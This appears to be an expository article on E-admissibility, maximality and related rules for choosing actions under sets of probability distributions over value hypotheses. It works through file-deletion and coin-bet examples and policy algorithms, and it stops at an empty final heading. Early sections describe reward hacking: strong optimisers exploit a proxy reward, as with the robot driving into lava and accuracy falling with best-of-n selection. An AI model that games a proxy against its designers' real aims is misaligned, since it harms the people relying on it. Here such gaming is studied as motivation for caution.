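# E-admissibility and maximality: decision rules that return a set of permissible actions

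## Uncertain objectives and the pessimism weight

E-admissibility and maximality are decision rules for an agent that cannot settle on one probability distribution and so works with a set of them. Both return a set of permissible actions, while most decision rules return a single best one. An action is E-admissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. It is maximal if no single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Statisticians and philosophers developed these rules mainly for uncertainty about facts, but the rules also apply to an agent that is unsure what its actions are worth. AI systems are often in that position, because nobody can write down exactly what they should aim for.

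### Where several value hypotheses come from

Developers train a system on a proxy, a score that they hope tracks what they really want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists the usual sources of this score: human annotations, labels from other AI models, and programs that check the output. A *value hypothesis* is one candidate account of what the agent's actions are really worth, such as a reward function (a formula that gives each outcome a number). The proxy taken at face value is one such hypothesis, but rarely the only one that fits the evidence.

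*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt. The designer writes a reward function that sends the robot quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass where possible. If the robot meets lava, which the designer never considered, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless reading, the reward function turns that into an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive straight in. The paper's solution is to treat the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers are more likely to write a function the better the behaviour it produces, by their real standards, in the settings they had in mind. On a map without lava, a function that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it produce the same behaviour. The evidence therefore doesn't favour either function,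 and the robot should keep both as possibilities.

If two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat such hypotheses as equally likely. This is a natural choice, but it is an input to the calculation, and nothing the designer wrote supports it over a 30 to 70 split.

### Why strong optimisation makes the choice matter

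This would be a minor worry if the hypotheses disagreed only about cases that never come up. Optimisation brings those cases up.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible outputs. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and they score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on a spurious feature. The proxy is 60 per cent acceptability and 40 per cent spurious feature, so it gives the three outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third output is rare in the system's ordinary behaviour, where the proxy and true acceptability rise together, so the proxy would pass a test on that behaviour. An agent that searches for the highest proxy score would still choose the third output, which is the least acceptable of the three.

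Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. A language model wrote many candidate answers to each problem, a learned reward model scored them, and the system chose the top-scoring answer. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates to a peak of 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

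Gao and colleagues found that true reward rises with roughly the square root of the distance that training moves a model from its starting point, then stalls or declines past some distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) builds on this finding and adds that the attainable gain also grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy reward. Squaring the size of the data set therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent. More feedback helps, but at that rate a designer cannot count on it to narrow the hypotheses to one.

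Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a stronger result for their own model: a capable enough agent that maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes ends up below a safety threshold that even aimless behaviour would meet, unless the proxy carries an impractically large amount of information about the true objective. An agent that optimises more weakly can do better than the aimless one. The main proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other (a second version allows groups of outcomes that share a value), and real values surely have more structure. The theorem is therefore a weak forecast, but its account of the mechanism seems right: a strong agent can reach outcomes about which the proxy carries no information, and two value hypotheses that agree about everything a weak agent could do may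 disagree completely about those outcomes.

### From one distribution to a credal set

An agent with a single probability distribution over the hypotheses can take the action with the highest *expected value*. To calculate this, it multiplies the action's value under each hypothesis by the probability of that hypothesis and adds up the results. Much of the work on learned rewards uses this rule or a simpler one. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) observed that methods inferring a whole distribution over reward functions often optimise only its average or its likeliest member.

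Expected value may not identify a single best option when the evidence does not fix the probability distribution. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) works through six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent. One bet has the highest expected value if the chance is below 40 per cent, another if it is between 40 per cent and two thirds, and a third if it is higher. Picking an exact figure would settle which bet is best, but the figure would be "necessarily arbitrary", and a slightly different one could change the answer.

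The alternative is to keep every probability distribution that the agent has no grounds to exclude. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a *credal set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member has one full assignment of probabilities. With two value hypotheses, the probability of the first is enough to describe each member, so the credal set is an interval, and its *width* is the length of that interval. An action has a range of expected values, with a lowest and a highest, rather than a single one.

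*Maximin* uses only the lowest expected value of each action over the credal set, and selects the action for which this value is highest. The technical literature calls the rule Γ-maximin to distinguish it from an older one that uses outcomes without any probabilities. Troffaes explains it as a game against an opponent who sees the agent's choice and then picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. The rule has an obvious appeal for the robot near the lava, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) includes maximising worst-case reward as one way to plan with the results of inverse reward design. Worst-case planning is also a field of its own, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates to the mid-2000s, but its standard problem is uncertainty about how the world responds to an action, with uncertain rewards as a related case.

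The standard complaint about maximin is that it is too cautious. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. The paper's method mixes a policy's average return over all the possible reward functions with its average return under the ones where it does worst, and the engineer chooses the proportions by hand.

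### Hurwicz's compromise

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the best-known mixture in a three-page discussion paper of February 1951. He had in mind an agent with no probabilities at all, who knows only how well each action does in each possible state of the world, and his rule scores an action by a weighted average of its best case and its worst case. Later writers carried the rule over to sets of distributions. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) gives that version and credits it to Ghirardato and colleagues (2004). With *w* for the weight, a number between 0 and 1:

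score = *w* × (lowest expected value) + (1 − *w*) × (highest expected value)

The number *w* is the *pessimism weight*. The rule is maximin when *w* = 1 and depends only on the best case when *w* = 0. Readers of the older literature should check which case the weight applies to, because Hurwicz applied it to the best case and many later authors apply it to the worst.

Hurwicz also had an argument for ignoring everything between the two extremes, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs. Suppose that an agent's preferences are transitive, that the agent never ranks an action below one that does worse in every state, that it makes no difference which state carries which payoff, and that splitting one state into two with the same payoff changes nothing. Then two actions with the same best case and the same worst case must be equally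 good. The argument is fragile, because a slightly stronger version of the second condition makes the four conditions contradictory. The conditions also do not determine a value for *w*, since a cautious agent and a reckless one can both satisfy them.

### Three actions and a threshold

An example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) shows how much can depend on that number. In the original example, the agent knows what it values but is unsure about the state of the world. This version replaces the two states with two hypotheses about what a client values, and the first has a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent manages the client's old files. The client wants the space back under the first hypothesis and the records under the second. Action *f* deletes the files, *g* keeps them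 all, and *h* compresses them into a slow archive, which is a mediocre result under either hypothesis.

| Action | Value under first hypothesis | Value under second hypothesis | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5*w* |
| *g* | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.5*w* |
| *h* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

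The expected value of *f* equals the probability of the first hypothesis, so it ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The expected value of *g* is one minus that probability, so it has the same range but is highest where that of *f* is lowest. Maximin selects *h* because its minimum expected value is 0.4, compared with 0.25 for both *f* and *g*.

Under the weighted rule, *f* and *g* always tie, with a score of 0.25*w* + 0.75(1 − *w*), or 0.75 − 0.5*w*. This equals *h*'s score of 0.4 when *w* is 0.7. Below 0.7 the agent takes *f* or *g*, and above 0.7 it takes *h*. The threshold depends on the payoffs. It would drop to 0.6 if *h* were worth 0.45 and rise to 0.9 if *h* were worth 0.3. Two engineers could agree on every payoff and on the range of probabilities but choose different weights, and the example gives no basis for preferring either choice. A weight of 0.6 would produce an agent that rejects the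 archive, while a weight of 0.8 would produce one that always uses it.

The example assumes that the payoffs are on a common scale, so that a full success under the first hypothesis is worth exactly as much as a full success under the second. This is a substantive assumption when the hypotheses are rival accounts of value, and all the arithmetic above depends on it.

### Attempts to fix the number

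*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports two proposals for determining the weight. One, from Strat, interprets it as the agent's own probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. This interpretation is hard to apply to the three actions. The unfavourable resolution gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.25 for *f* and 0.75 for *g*. These resolutions are incompatible, but a weight of 0.8 would give each a probability of 0.8, for a total of 1.6. Strat's interpretation can work here only if how the ambiguity resolves depends on which action the agent takes.

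The other proposal sets the weight equal to a measure of ambiguity, so that a more uncertain agent is more cautious. With two hypotheses, the measure reduces to the width of the interval, here 0.5, and the agent would take *f* or *g*. This gives a definite weight, but it is unclear why the weight should equal the ambiguity rather than some multiple of it. If the weight were twice the ambiguity, it would be 1 and the agent would take *h*.

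Engineers who train language models face a closely related problem when they train several reward models and the models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) compares three ways to combine the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a penalty that grows with the disagreement. The size of the penalty is normally a free setting. The paper derives a default for it from the setting that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. It notes that the two settings play distinct roles and are tied together for simplicity, and that a designer could multiply the default by a constant to get the desired degree of pessimism. That constant is still a free setting, with a suggested value of one.

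Experimenters can choose the pessimism weight by testing when they know the correct answers. Yu and colleagues correct for over-optimisation by penalising answers unlike those the model typically writes. On school mathematics problems, with 512 candidates, accuracy was 71.2 per cent with no penalty, 76.0 at a strength of 0.4, 81.0 at 0.8, and 79.8 when answers were chosen by the penalty alone. On harder reasoning tasks, however, the penalty alone did far better than a mixture of penalty and reward model, by 22.1 per cent to 11.0. The right amount of pessimism changed with the task, and the experimenters could see this only because every problem had a known correct answer. An agent that is unsure what its client values has no such answers to check against.

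### Rules without a weight

Set-valued rules come from a line of work that does not use a pessimism weight. The statistician I. J. Good was defending the use of sets of probabilities by 1952, and Troffaes traces E-admissibility to Good and to Levi, who formulated it in the 1970s. Levi's version already allowed for unsettled values by combining a set of probabilities with a set of utilities, according to the *Isaac Levi memorial for IJAR special issue*. The economist Amartya Sen used maximal options, those that no available alternative beats, in the theory of social choice, and the statistician Peter Walley named maximality and established it in the theory of imprecise probability. E-admissibility and maximality both sort the available actions into permissible and impermissible by comparing their expected values across the credal set, and neither rule chooses among the permissible actions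 when there are several.

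## How the two rules work

Let *A* be the set of available actions, *C* the credal set, and Eₚ(*a*) the expected value of action *a* under a distribution *p*.

*a* is E-admissible if there is a *p* in *C* such that, for every *b* in *A*, Eₚ(*a*) ≥ Eₚ(*b*).

*a* is maximal if, for every *b* in *A*, there is a *p* in *C* such that Eₚ(*a*) ≥ Eₚ(*b*).

E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". An action is E-admissible (the E stands for "expectation") if there is a distribution in the credal set under which, for every rival, the action's expected value is at least as high as the rival's. An action is maximal if, for every rival, there is a distribution in the set under which the action's expected value is at least as high as that rival's. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* points out that this distribution may change from rival to rival. Equivalently,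 an action is maximal if no single rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

Every E-admissible action is also maximal. If an action *a* is best under some distribution *p* in the set, then no rival has a higher expected value than *a* under *p*, so no rival can have a higher expected value than *a* under every distribution in the set.

A maximal action need not be E-admissible, as the example of the client's files shows. The probability *p* of the first hypothesis lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Deleting the files (*f*) has expected value *p*, keeping them (*g*) has 1 − *p*, and the slow archive (*h*) has 0.4. Deleting is best when *p* is at least 0.5 and keeping is best when *p* is at most 0.5, so both are E-admissible. The archive is not E-admissible, because the better of *f* and *g* is always worth at least 0.5. It is still maximal, because neither *f* nor *g*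 is better than it across the whole interval. The archive is at least as good as *f* when *p* is 0.4 or less, and at least as good as *g* when *p* is 0.6 or more. Maximality therefore permits all three actions, while E-admissibility permits only *f* and *g*.

Whether the two rules disagree about the archive depends on how good a compromise it is. If it were worth 0.5 or more under both hypotheses, both rules would permit it. If it were worth less than 0.25, both would forbid it, because *f* and *g* would each have a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Between those values, only maximality permits it.

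Ties can cause problems at the edges of the credal set. If *C* includes the distribution that is certain of the first hypothesis, an action that ties for best under that hypothesis is E-admissible, even if another action does equally well under the first hypothesis and better under the second. Troffaes discards such actions before applying either rule, and Walley included a similar condition in his definition of maximality.

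An agent may be unsure about facts and values at once. *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2009) represents this with a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution over states of the world and a utility function, and permits any action that is best under at least one pair. Machine-learning researchers use the same rules for uncertainty about facts. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists maximin, maximality and E-admissibility as the main candidates for acting on a credal set. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) states all three for classification, where the actions are the labels a system could give an input.

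### Six bets on a coin

The coin example from Troffaes distinguishes between more decision rules than the three file actions do. The probability of heads, *p*, lies between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Lowest | Highest | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4*p* | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4*p* | 1.20 | 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
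| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + *p* | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5*p* | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, interval dominance, maximin |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4*p* − 0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | interval dominance |

As *p* rises, the best bet is first 2, then 3, then 1. Those three bets are E-admissible and the others are not.

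Maximality adds bet 5, the safe one. Bet 5 is at least as good as bet 3 when *p* is 0.35 or less, and at least as good as bet 2 when *p* is 0.4125 or more, so neither bet beats it at every *p* in the interval. No *p* meets both conditions, so bet 5 is never best and is not E-admissible. Maximality still removes bet 6, because bet 1 beats it at every *p*, by a margin that falls from 0.188 to 0.02. It also removes bet 4, which only bet 5 beats at every *p*, so an action that is never best can still exclude another.

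*Interval dominance* is a weaker rule that compares only the ranges of expected values. It removes an action if some rival's lowest expected value is above the action's highest. The highest minimum in the table is 2.35, so the rule removes only bet 4, whose expected value never exceeds 2.30. Bet 6 stays because the rule compares its best value, at *p* = 0.70, with bet 1's worst, at *p* = 0.28, although the coin cannot have both probabilities. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* judges the resulting set too large for this reason.

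The same review describes another rule that uses only the two ends of each range. It ranks one action above another if its lowest and highest expected values are both higher, which is equivalent to its having a higher weighted score for every possible pessimism weight. The rule therefore seems to suit someone who accepts Hurwicz's formula but has no idea which weight to use. In the coin example, it eliminates bet 1 because bet 2 has both a higher minimum (1.20 against 1.12) and a higher maximum (2.88 against 2.80), even though bet 1 is the best of all six if the probability of heads is above two thirds. This happens because the ends of the ranges don't show which distributions produce them, and bets 1 and 2 do well under opposite distributions. E-admissibility and maximality avoid this loss by always comparing two actions under the same distribution.

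Maximin selects only bet 5, just as it selects the archive in the file example. Troffaes proves that a maximin action is always maximal, but these two cases show that it need not be E-admissible. An action chosen using any pessimism weight is also maximal when the credal set is closed. If one action beats another under every distribution in such a set, its lowest and highest expected values are both higher, so its weighted score is higher too. However, some weights lead to actions that are not E-admissible. For example, an agent with a weight above 0.7 would choose the archive.

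### When the two rules agree

When there are only two actions, the rules always return the same set. Each action is compared with only one alternative, so it doesn't matter whether the distribution may differ between comparisons.

The two rules also agree in larger problems if the agent may choose at random and the credal set is closed and convex. A closed set includes its boundary, and a convex set includes every weighted average of two of its members. An interval that includes its endpoints is both. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between deleting the client's files and keeping them. The expected value is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. This beats the archive's 0.4 under every distribution, so the archive is no longer maximal. Among the six bets, choosing bet 2 with 20 per cent probability and bet 3 with 80 per cent yields an average of 2.4 on both heads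 and tails, which beats bet 5 under every distribution.

Walley proved the general result that if an action is not best under any distribution in the credal set, some random mixture of E-admissible actions beats it under all of them. Schervish and colleagues re-established and extended this result. For a finite number of actions, the minimax theorem of game theory gives a short proof. Let *a* be an action that is never best, and imagine an opponent who picks a distribution *p* from the credal set to minimize the agent's largest possible gain over *a*. This largest gain is positive for every *p* because *a* is never best, and its minimum is positive because the credal set is closed. By the minimax theorem, the agent has a single mixture of actions that gains at least that minimum over *a* under every *p*.

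No mixture of actions can remove an E-admissible action. Under the distribution that makes the E-admissible action best, a mixture's expected value is an average of the expected values of the actions in it, and none of these is higher than the E-admissible action's expected value.

Randomisation can also change what maximin selects. The coin toss between *f* and *g* guarantees an expected value of 0.5, so a maximin agent that may randomise would prefer the toss to the archive. Grand-Clément gives a similar case with one state and two actions, in which the best policy against the worst reward function takes each action half the time. The guarantee holds only before the toss. Afterwards, the client has either a complete success or a complete failure. Someone who still prefers the archive is concerned about a risk that the example's expected values leave out.

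The condition that the credal set is closed is needed. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three acts, three states and a credal set that lacks part of its boundary. One act would be best only at distributions on the missing part, so it is not E-admissible, but no mixture of the other two beats it at every distribution in the set. Adding the distribution with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to the set makes the act E-admissible. Such cases are unlikely to trouble an engineer, since bounds such as "at least 0.25" always produce a closed set.

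### Finding the sets by linear programming

With two hypotheses, a reader can find both sets by drawing each action's expected value as a straight line. The standard tool for more hypotheses is a *linear program*, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. This works because expected value is linear in the probabilities and people usually describe a credal set by linear bounds, such as "the first hypothesis has a probability of at least 0.25" or "the second is no less likely than the third".

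To test for maximality, the agent takes each ordered pair of actions *a* and *b* and computes the smallest value of Eₚ(*b*) − Eₚ(*a*) over the credal set. If that minimum is above zero, *b* has a higher expectation than *a* under every *p* in the set, so *a* is not maximal. With *n* actions this requires *n*² − *n* minimisations, or 30 for the six bets.

E-admissibility requires only one linear program per action, in a method from Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*. For an action *a*, the steps are:

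1. Treat the probabilities of the hypotheses as unknowns, none of them below zero, and call their sum *z*.
2. Add the bounds that describe the credal set.
3. For each rival, add the constraint that the expected value of *a* is at least as high as the rival's.
4. Maximise *z*, without letting it exceed 1.
5. If *z* reaches 1, the unknowns form a distribution in the credal set under which *a* is best, so *a* is E-admissible. If *z* stays below 1, or the constraints have no solution at all, *a* is not E-admissible.

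For the archive, with unknowns *p*₁ and *p*₂, step 3 gives 0.4*z* ≥ *p*₁ and 0.4*z* ≥ *p*₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0.8*z* ≥ *z*, which is possible only if *z* is zero, so the archive fails the test. Deleting the files passes, because *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.4 satisfy every constraint and add up to 1.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* gives another version of the test, which also measures how far an action is from passing. It adds a non-negative correction to the comparison with each rival, just large enough to make the action at least as good as that rival, and minimises the total. An action is E-admissible if the total can be zero. The smallest total for the archive is 0.2, which occurs, for example, at *p* = 0.5, where the archive falls 0.1 short of each rival.

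How much computation each rule needs depends on how the credal set is described. Troffaes counts *n* linear programs for E-admissibility, each with *n* extra constraints, and *n*² − *n* smaller ones for maximality. Belief functions are a special way of describing a credal set, for which a simple sum gives the lowest expected value of any action or difference between actions, so maximality needs no linear programs. The belief-function review correctly describes E-admissibility as much more computationally demanding in that setting.

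An agent can save effort by first using interval dominance to discard some actions. This test needs only the lowest and highest expected value of each action, 2*n* figures in all, and removes only actions that are neither maximal nor E-admissible, so Troffaes recommends it as a first pass. The benefit depends on the algorithm that follows. In *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions*, Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2019) compared a new algorithm for finding maximal actions with two earlier ones on randomly generated problems. According to *Linear programming algorithms for lower previsions* (2019), a doctoral thesis on the same algorithms, the first pass sped up only one of the three, and the new algorithm, run without it, was fastest in every scenario.

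Linear programs work with the bounds of the credal set, so they do not need a list of its members. Such a list can be very long. In *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice*, Troffaes gives an upper limit on how many distributions must be listed for every member of an arbitrary credal set to be close to a listed one. At a fairly coarse tolerance of 0.2, the limit is about 2,000 distributions for four states and about 80 million for eight. An agent whose credal set has no simple description may therefore be unable to compute its permissible set exactly.

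### From actions to policies

An agent that acts over many steps chooses a *policy*, a rule that specifies an action for every situation. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

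If only the rewards are uncertain, the definitions carry over almost unchanged. As Grand-Clément emphasises, the value of a policy is linear in the reward function. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. A policy's expected value over several value hypotheses is therefore its value under one averaged reward function, in which each hypothesis is weighted by its probability. Each distribution in the credal set gives one such average, and a policy is E-admissible exactly when it is optimal for at least one of them.

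In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) call a policy *nondominated* if it is optimal for at least one reward function in a feasible set, which might come from a user's answers to questions or from an expert's bounds. This is the definition of E-admissibility, although the word "nondominated" suggests maximality.

The difference between the two rules often disappears for complete policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the returns of all policies, including random ones, form a convex shape with flat sides, whose corners are the returns of deterministic policies. The theorem about random mixtures therefore applies, and the two rules agree when the set of reward functions is closed and convex. They can still differ if the agent must follow a deterministic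 policy.

Research on agents with several objectives has a parallel pair of concepts. A return is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other return is better on one objective without being worse on another. The *convex coverage set* contains the returns that are optimal for some weighting of the objectives, and *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it is a subset of the frontier. With the two hypotheses about the client as objectives, the archive's payoffs (0.4, 0.4) are on the frontier alongside (1, 0) and (0, 1), but they are not in the convex coverage set. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to language models that produce a set of responses to one prompt, and calls a response "supported" if it is the best one for some weighting of the reward components.

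### Moving from one reward region to the next

Checking every policy separately is feasible only in tiny problems. A process with 64 states and 5 actions has 5⁶⁴ deterministic policies, a number with 45 digits. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, find the nondominated policies without checking the rest.

The algorithm starts with any feasible reward function, computes an optimal policy for it, and then finds the other reward functions for which that policy stays optimal. The policy is optimal as long as changing its action in any single state would not improve it. Each possible change gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and the reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities form a region with flat sides. For each side, the algorithm solves a small linear program to look for a feasible reward function just beyond it. If there is one,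 the algorithm computes an optimal policy there, adds the policy to the list if it is new, and later explores that policy's region in the same way. Together the regions fill the whole feasible set, and every region can be reached from every other by crossing sides, so the list is complete when no unexplored region remains.

The six bets illustrate this in one dimension. At *p* = 0.28 the best choice is bet 2, whose region ends at 0.4. Just beyond that point bet 3 is best, and its region ends at two thirds. Bet 1 is best from there to the end of the interval, 0.70. The procedure finds the three E-admissible bets in three steps and never returns bets 4, 5 or 6.

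An earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier also builds the list one policy at a time, but it compares each candidate with every policy found so far, so the comparisons become slower as the list grows. The work Oh and Kim's method does for each policy doesn't depend on the length of the list, so its running time is proportional to the number of nondominated policies. In their experiments it was orders of magnitude faster. For problems with several objectives, Li and colleagues use the fact that neighbouring corners of the Pareto frontier almost always correspond to policies that differ in a single state. Their algorithm solves a full decision problem only once, then compares each policy with those that differ from it in one state.

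### How many policies remain

Even a fast algorithm takes a long time if the list of nondominated policies is long. Regan and Boutilier generated random decision processes to see what determines its length. When rewards depended on two yes-or-no features, the average number of nondominated policies rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 as the number of states went from 4 to 64. They then kept 64 states and increased the number of independent quantities in the reward function.

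| Independent reward quantities | Average number of nondominated policies | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 759.6 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Individual problems vary widely around these averages, but the trend is clear. Oh and Kim found the same pattern. With 64 states, going from three reward quantities to four raised the average from about 1,250 policies to about 10,700. The length of the list depends much more on how many ways the reward function can vary than on the size of the agent's world. An agent may have only a handful of permissible policies if it is unsure between two value hypotheses, but thousands if it is unsure about eight separate trade-offs.

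An incomplete list is sometimes enough. Regan and Boutilier wanted the list to find the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward function. In problems with 256 states, the first 500 policies were enough to compute that worst-case regret to within 2 per cent. Their *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* adds an algorithm that bounds the error, so for any feasible reward function, the best policy on the list comes within a known distance of the best policy overall. They also shorten the list as users answer questions, because each answer rules out some reward functions and they can drop policies that were optimal only for those.

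There can be far fewer permissible first actions than permissible policies. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives an extreme example with two initial actions. One collects nothing, and the other leads to a series of *d* decisions about whether to collect different kinds of reward, one kind per decision. Each kind may turn out to be desirable or undesirable, so any of the 2*ᵈ* patterns of collecting and declining could be the only optimal one. For *d* = 20, a complete list needs 1,048,576 policies. But the action that leads to the decisions begins an optimal policy in every case, so a menu of first actions needs only that action. The agent then has to plan the remaining steps when it reaches them.

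## Which of the two rules to use

One standard test of a decision rule is whether someone could use a *Dutch book* to exploit an agent that follows it. A Dutch book is a collection of bets that the agent would accept one at a time but that together lose money whatever happens. Schervish and colleagues proved that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all pass this test, provided the agent accepts only bets that the rule strictly prefers to not betting. The test therefore gives no reason to choose one of these rules over another. In practice, the choice depends on whether to permit compromises like the slow archive, which maximality permits and E-admissibility forbids.

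### The case for E-admissibility

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, began with an agent that is committed to one exact probability but cannot work out what it is. Even this agent can rule out archiving, because whatever the probability is, either deleting or keeping is better. An agent with no exact probability has a range of them instead, and archiving is not best under any of those either. Levi held that nobody should judge an action permissible if no admitted distribution makes it best, just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as a possibility. Levi had once allowed maximality in special cases, but withdrew the exception after criticism from Seidenfeld.

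Levi's other argument uses two versions of a choice between two gambles and no gamble. The probability of the first state can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Action | Version 1, first state | Version 1, second state | Version 2, first state | Version 2, second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 55 | −45 | 45 | −55 |
| Gamble 2 | −45 | 55 | −55 | 45 |
| No gamble | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In version 1, at least one gamble is worth 5 or more at every probability, so refusing both is never best. In version 2, refusing is best whenever the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore permits a refusal only in version 2. Maximality permits all three actions in both versions, because any two of them are incomparable. Levi objects that maximality ignores a relevant difference, since it uses the expected values only to check whether all the distributions agree about a pair of actions.

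### The case for maximality

An agent may know that one of the two gambles is better than nothing without knowing which. If it has to pick one, it may choose wrongly and lose 45, a risk it avoids by taking nothing. Archiving the client's files likewise spares the agent from guessing whether to delete or keep them. Maximality permits these hedges, but E-admissibility removes them before any selection rule is applied. An agent that uses E-admissibility can therefore never choose the archive, however cautious its designer wanted it to be.

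Maximality also follows from pairwise preference alone. An agent that uses it can justify every rejection by naming a single available action that is better under every distribution. An agent that uses E-admissibility can't always do this. E-admissibility permits both actions when the choice is between the archive and deletion, or between the archive and keeping the files. But when all three actions are available, it forbids the archive, although neither of the others is better than the archive across the whole interval. This violates Sen's property γ, which requires that an action permissible in each of several menus also be permissible in the menu that combines them.

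Levi accepted the violation. Permitting the archive in a choice between two actions means only that it is best of the two under some admitted distribution, and the distributions that favour it over deletion need not be the ones that favour it over keeping. In *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, De Bock and de Cooman (2021) interpret rejecting an action as holding that at least one of the others is better, without necessarily knowing which. On this reading, the agent's justification for rejecting the archive is that either deletion or keeping is better.

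Adding a coin toss between deletion and keeping to the menu would rule out the archive option under both rules, and Walley thought it reasonable to assume that agents can randomise. Levi replied that menus with every random mixture are the exception, since otherwise nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, takes a position that doesn't depend on whether a coin is available. One of its axioms requires that an action that would be unacceptable with mixtures on the menu is also unacceptable without them. Maximality violates this axiom, and *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) drops a convexity axiom because that axiom is hard to reconcile with maximality.

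### The conditions behind each rule

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, derived both rules from conditions on choices, without assuming any probabilities at the start. The raw material is a list of what an agent would reject from every possible finite menu. Both rules require the following:

- If the agent rejects an action, it holds that some other action on the menu is better by a positive margin. It need not know which action or how large the margin is.
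- Adding the same payoffs to every action on a menu changes nothing.
- A certain gain is an improvement, and so is any sum of improvements.

One further condition then determines the rule. De Bock calls the condition for maximality "binary", which means that an action is permissible on a menu exactly when it is permissible against each of the other actions alone. The condition for E-admissibility is "mixing", which means that if some mixture of the other actions is better than a given action, at least one of those other actions is also better than the given action.

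An agent that meets both conditions maximises expected value under a single distribution. De Bock also proved that the two rules agree on every menu only if the credal set contains just one distribution. An agent with a larger credal set therefore cannot meet both conditions.

Mixing seems the harder one to give up. Under any distribution, the expected value of a coin toss between deletion and keeping is the average of their expected values, so the toss can be better than the archive only if deletion or keeping is also better. The remaining argument for the archive is that choosing between deletion and keeping risks picking the wrong one. That risk is a good reason for caution, and a designer who cares about it can reasonably choose maximality, but it doesn't support the idea that the archive might be the best action.

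### A tolerance between the two rules

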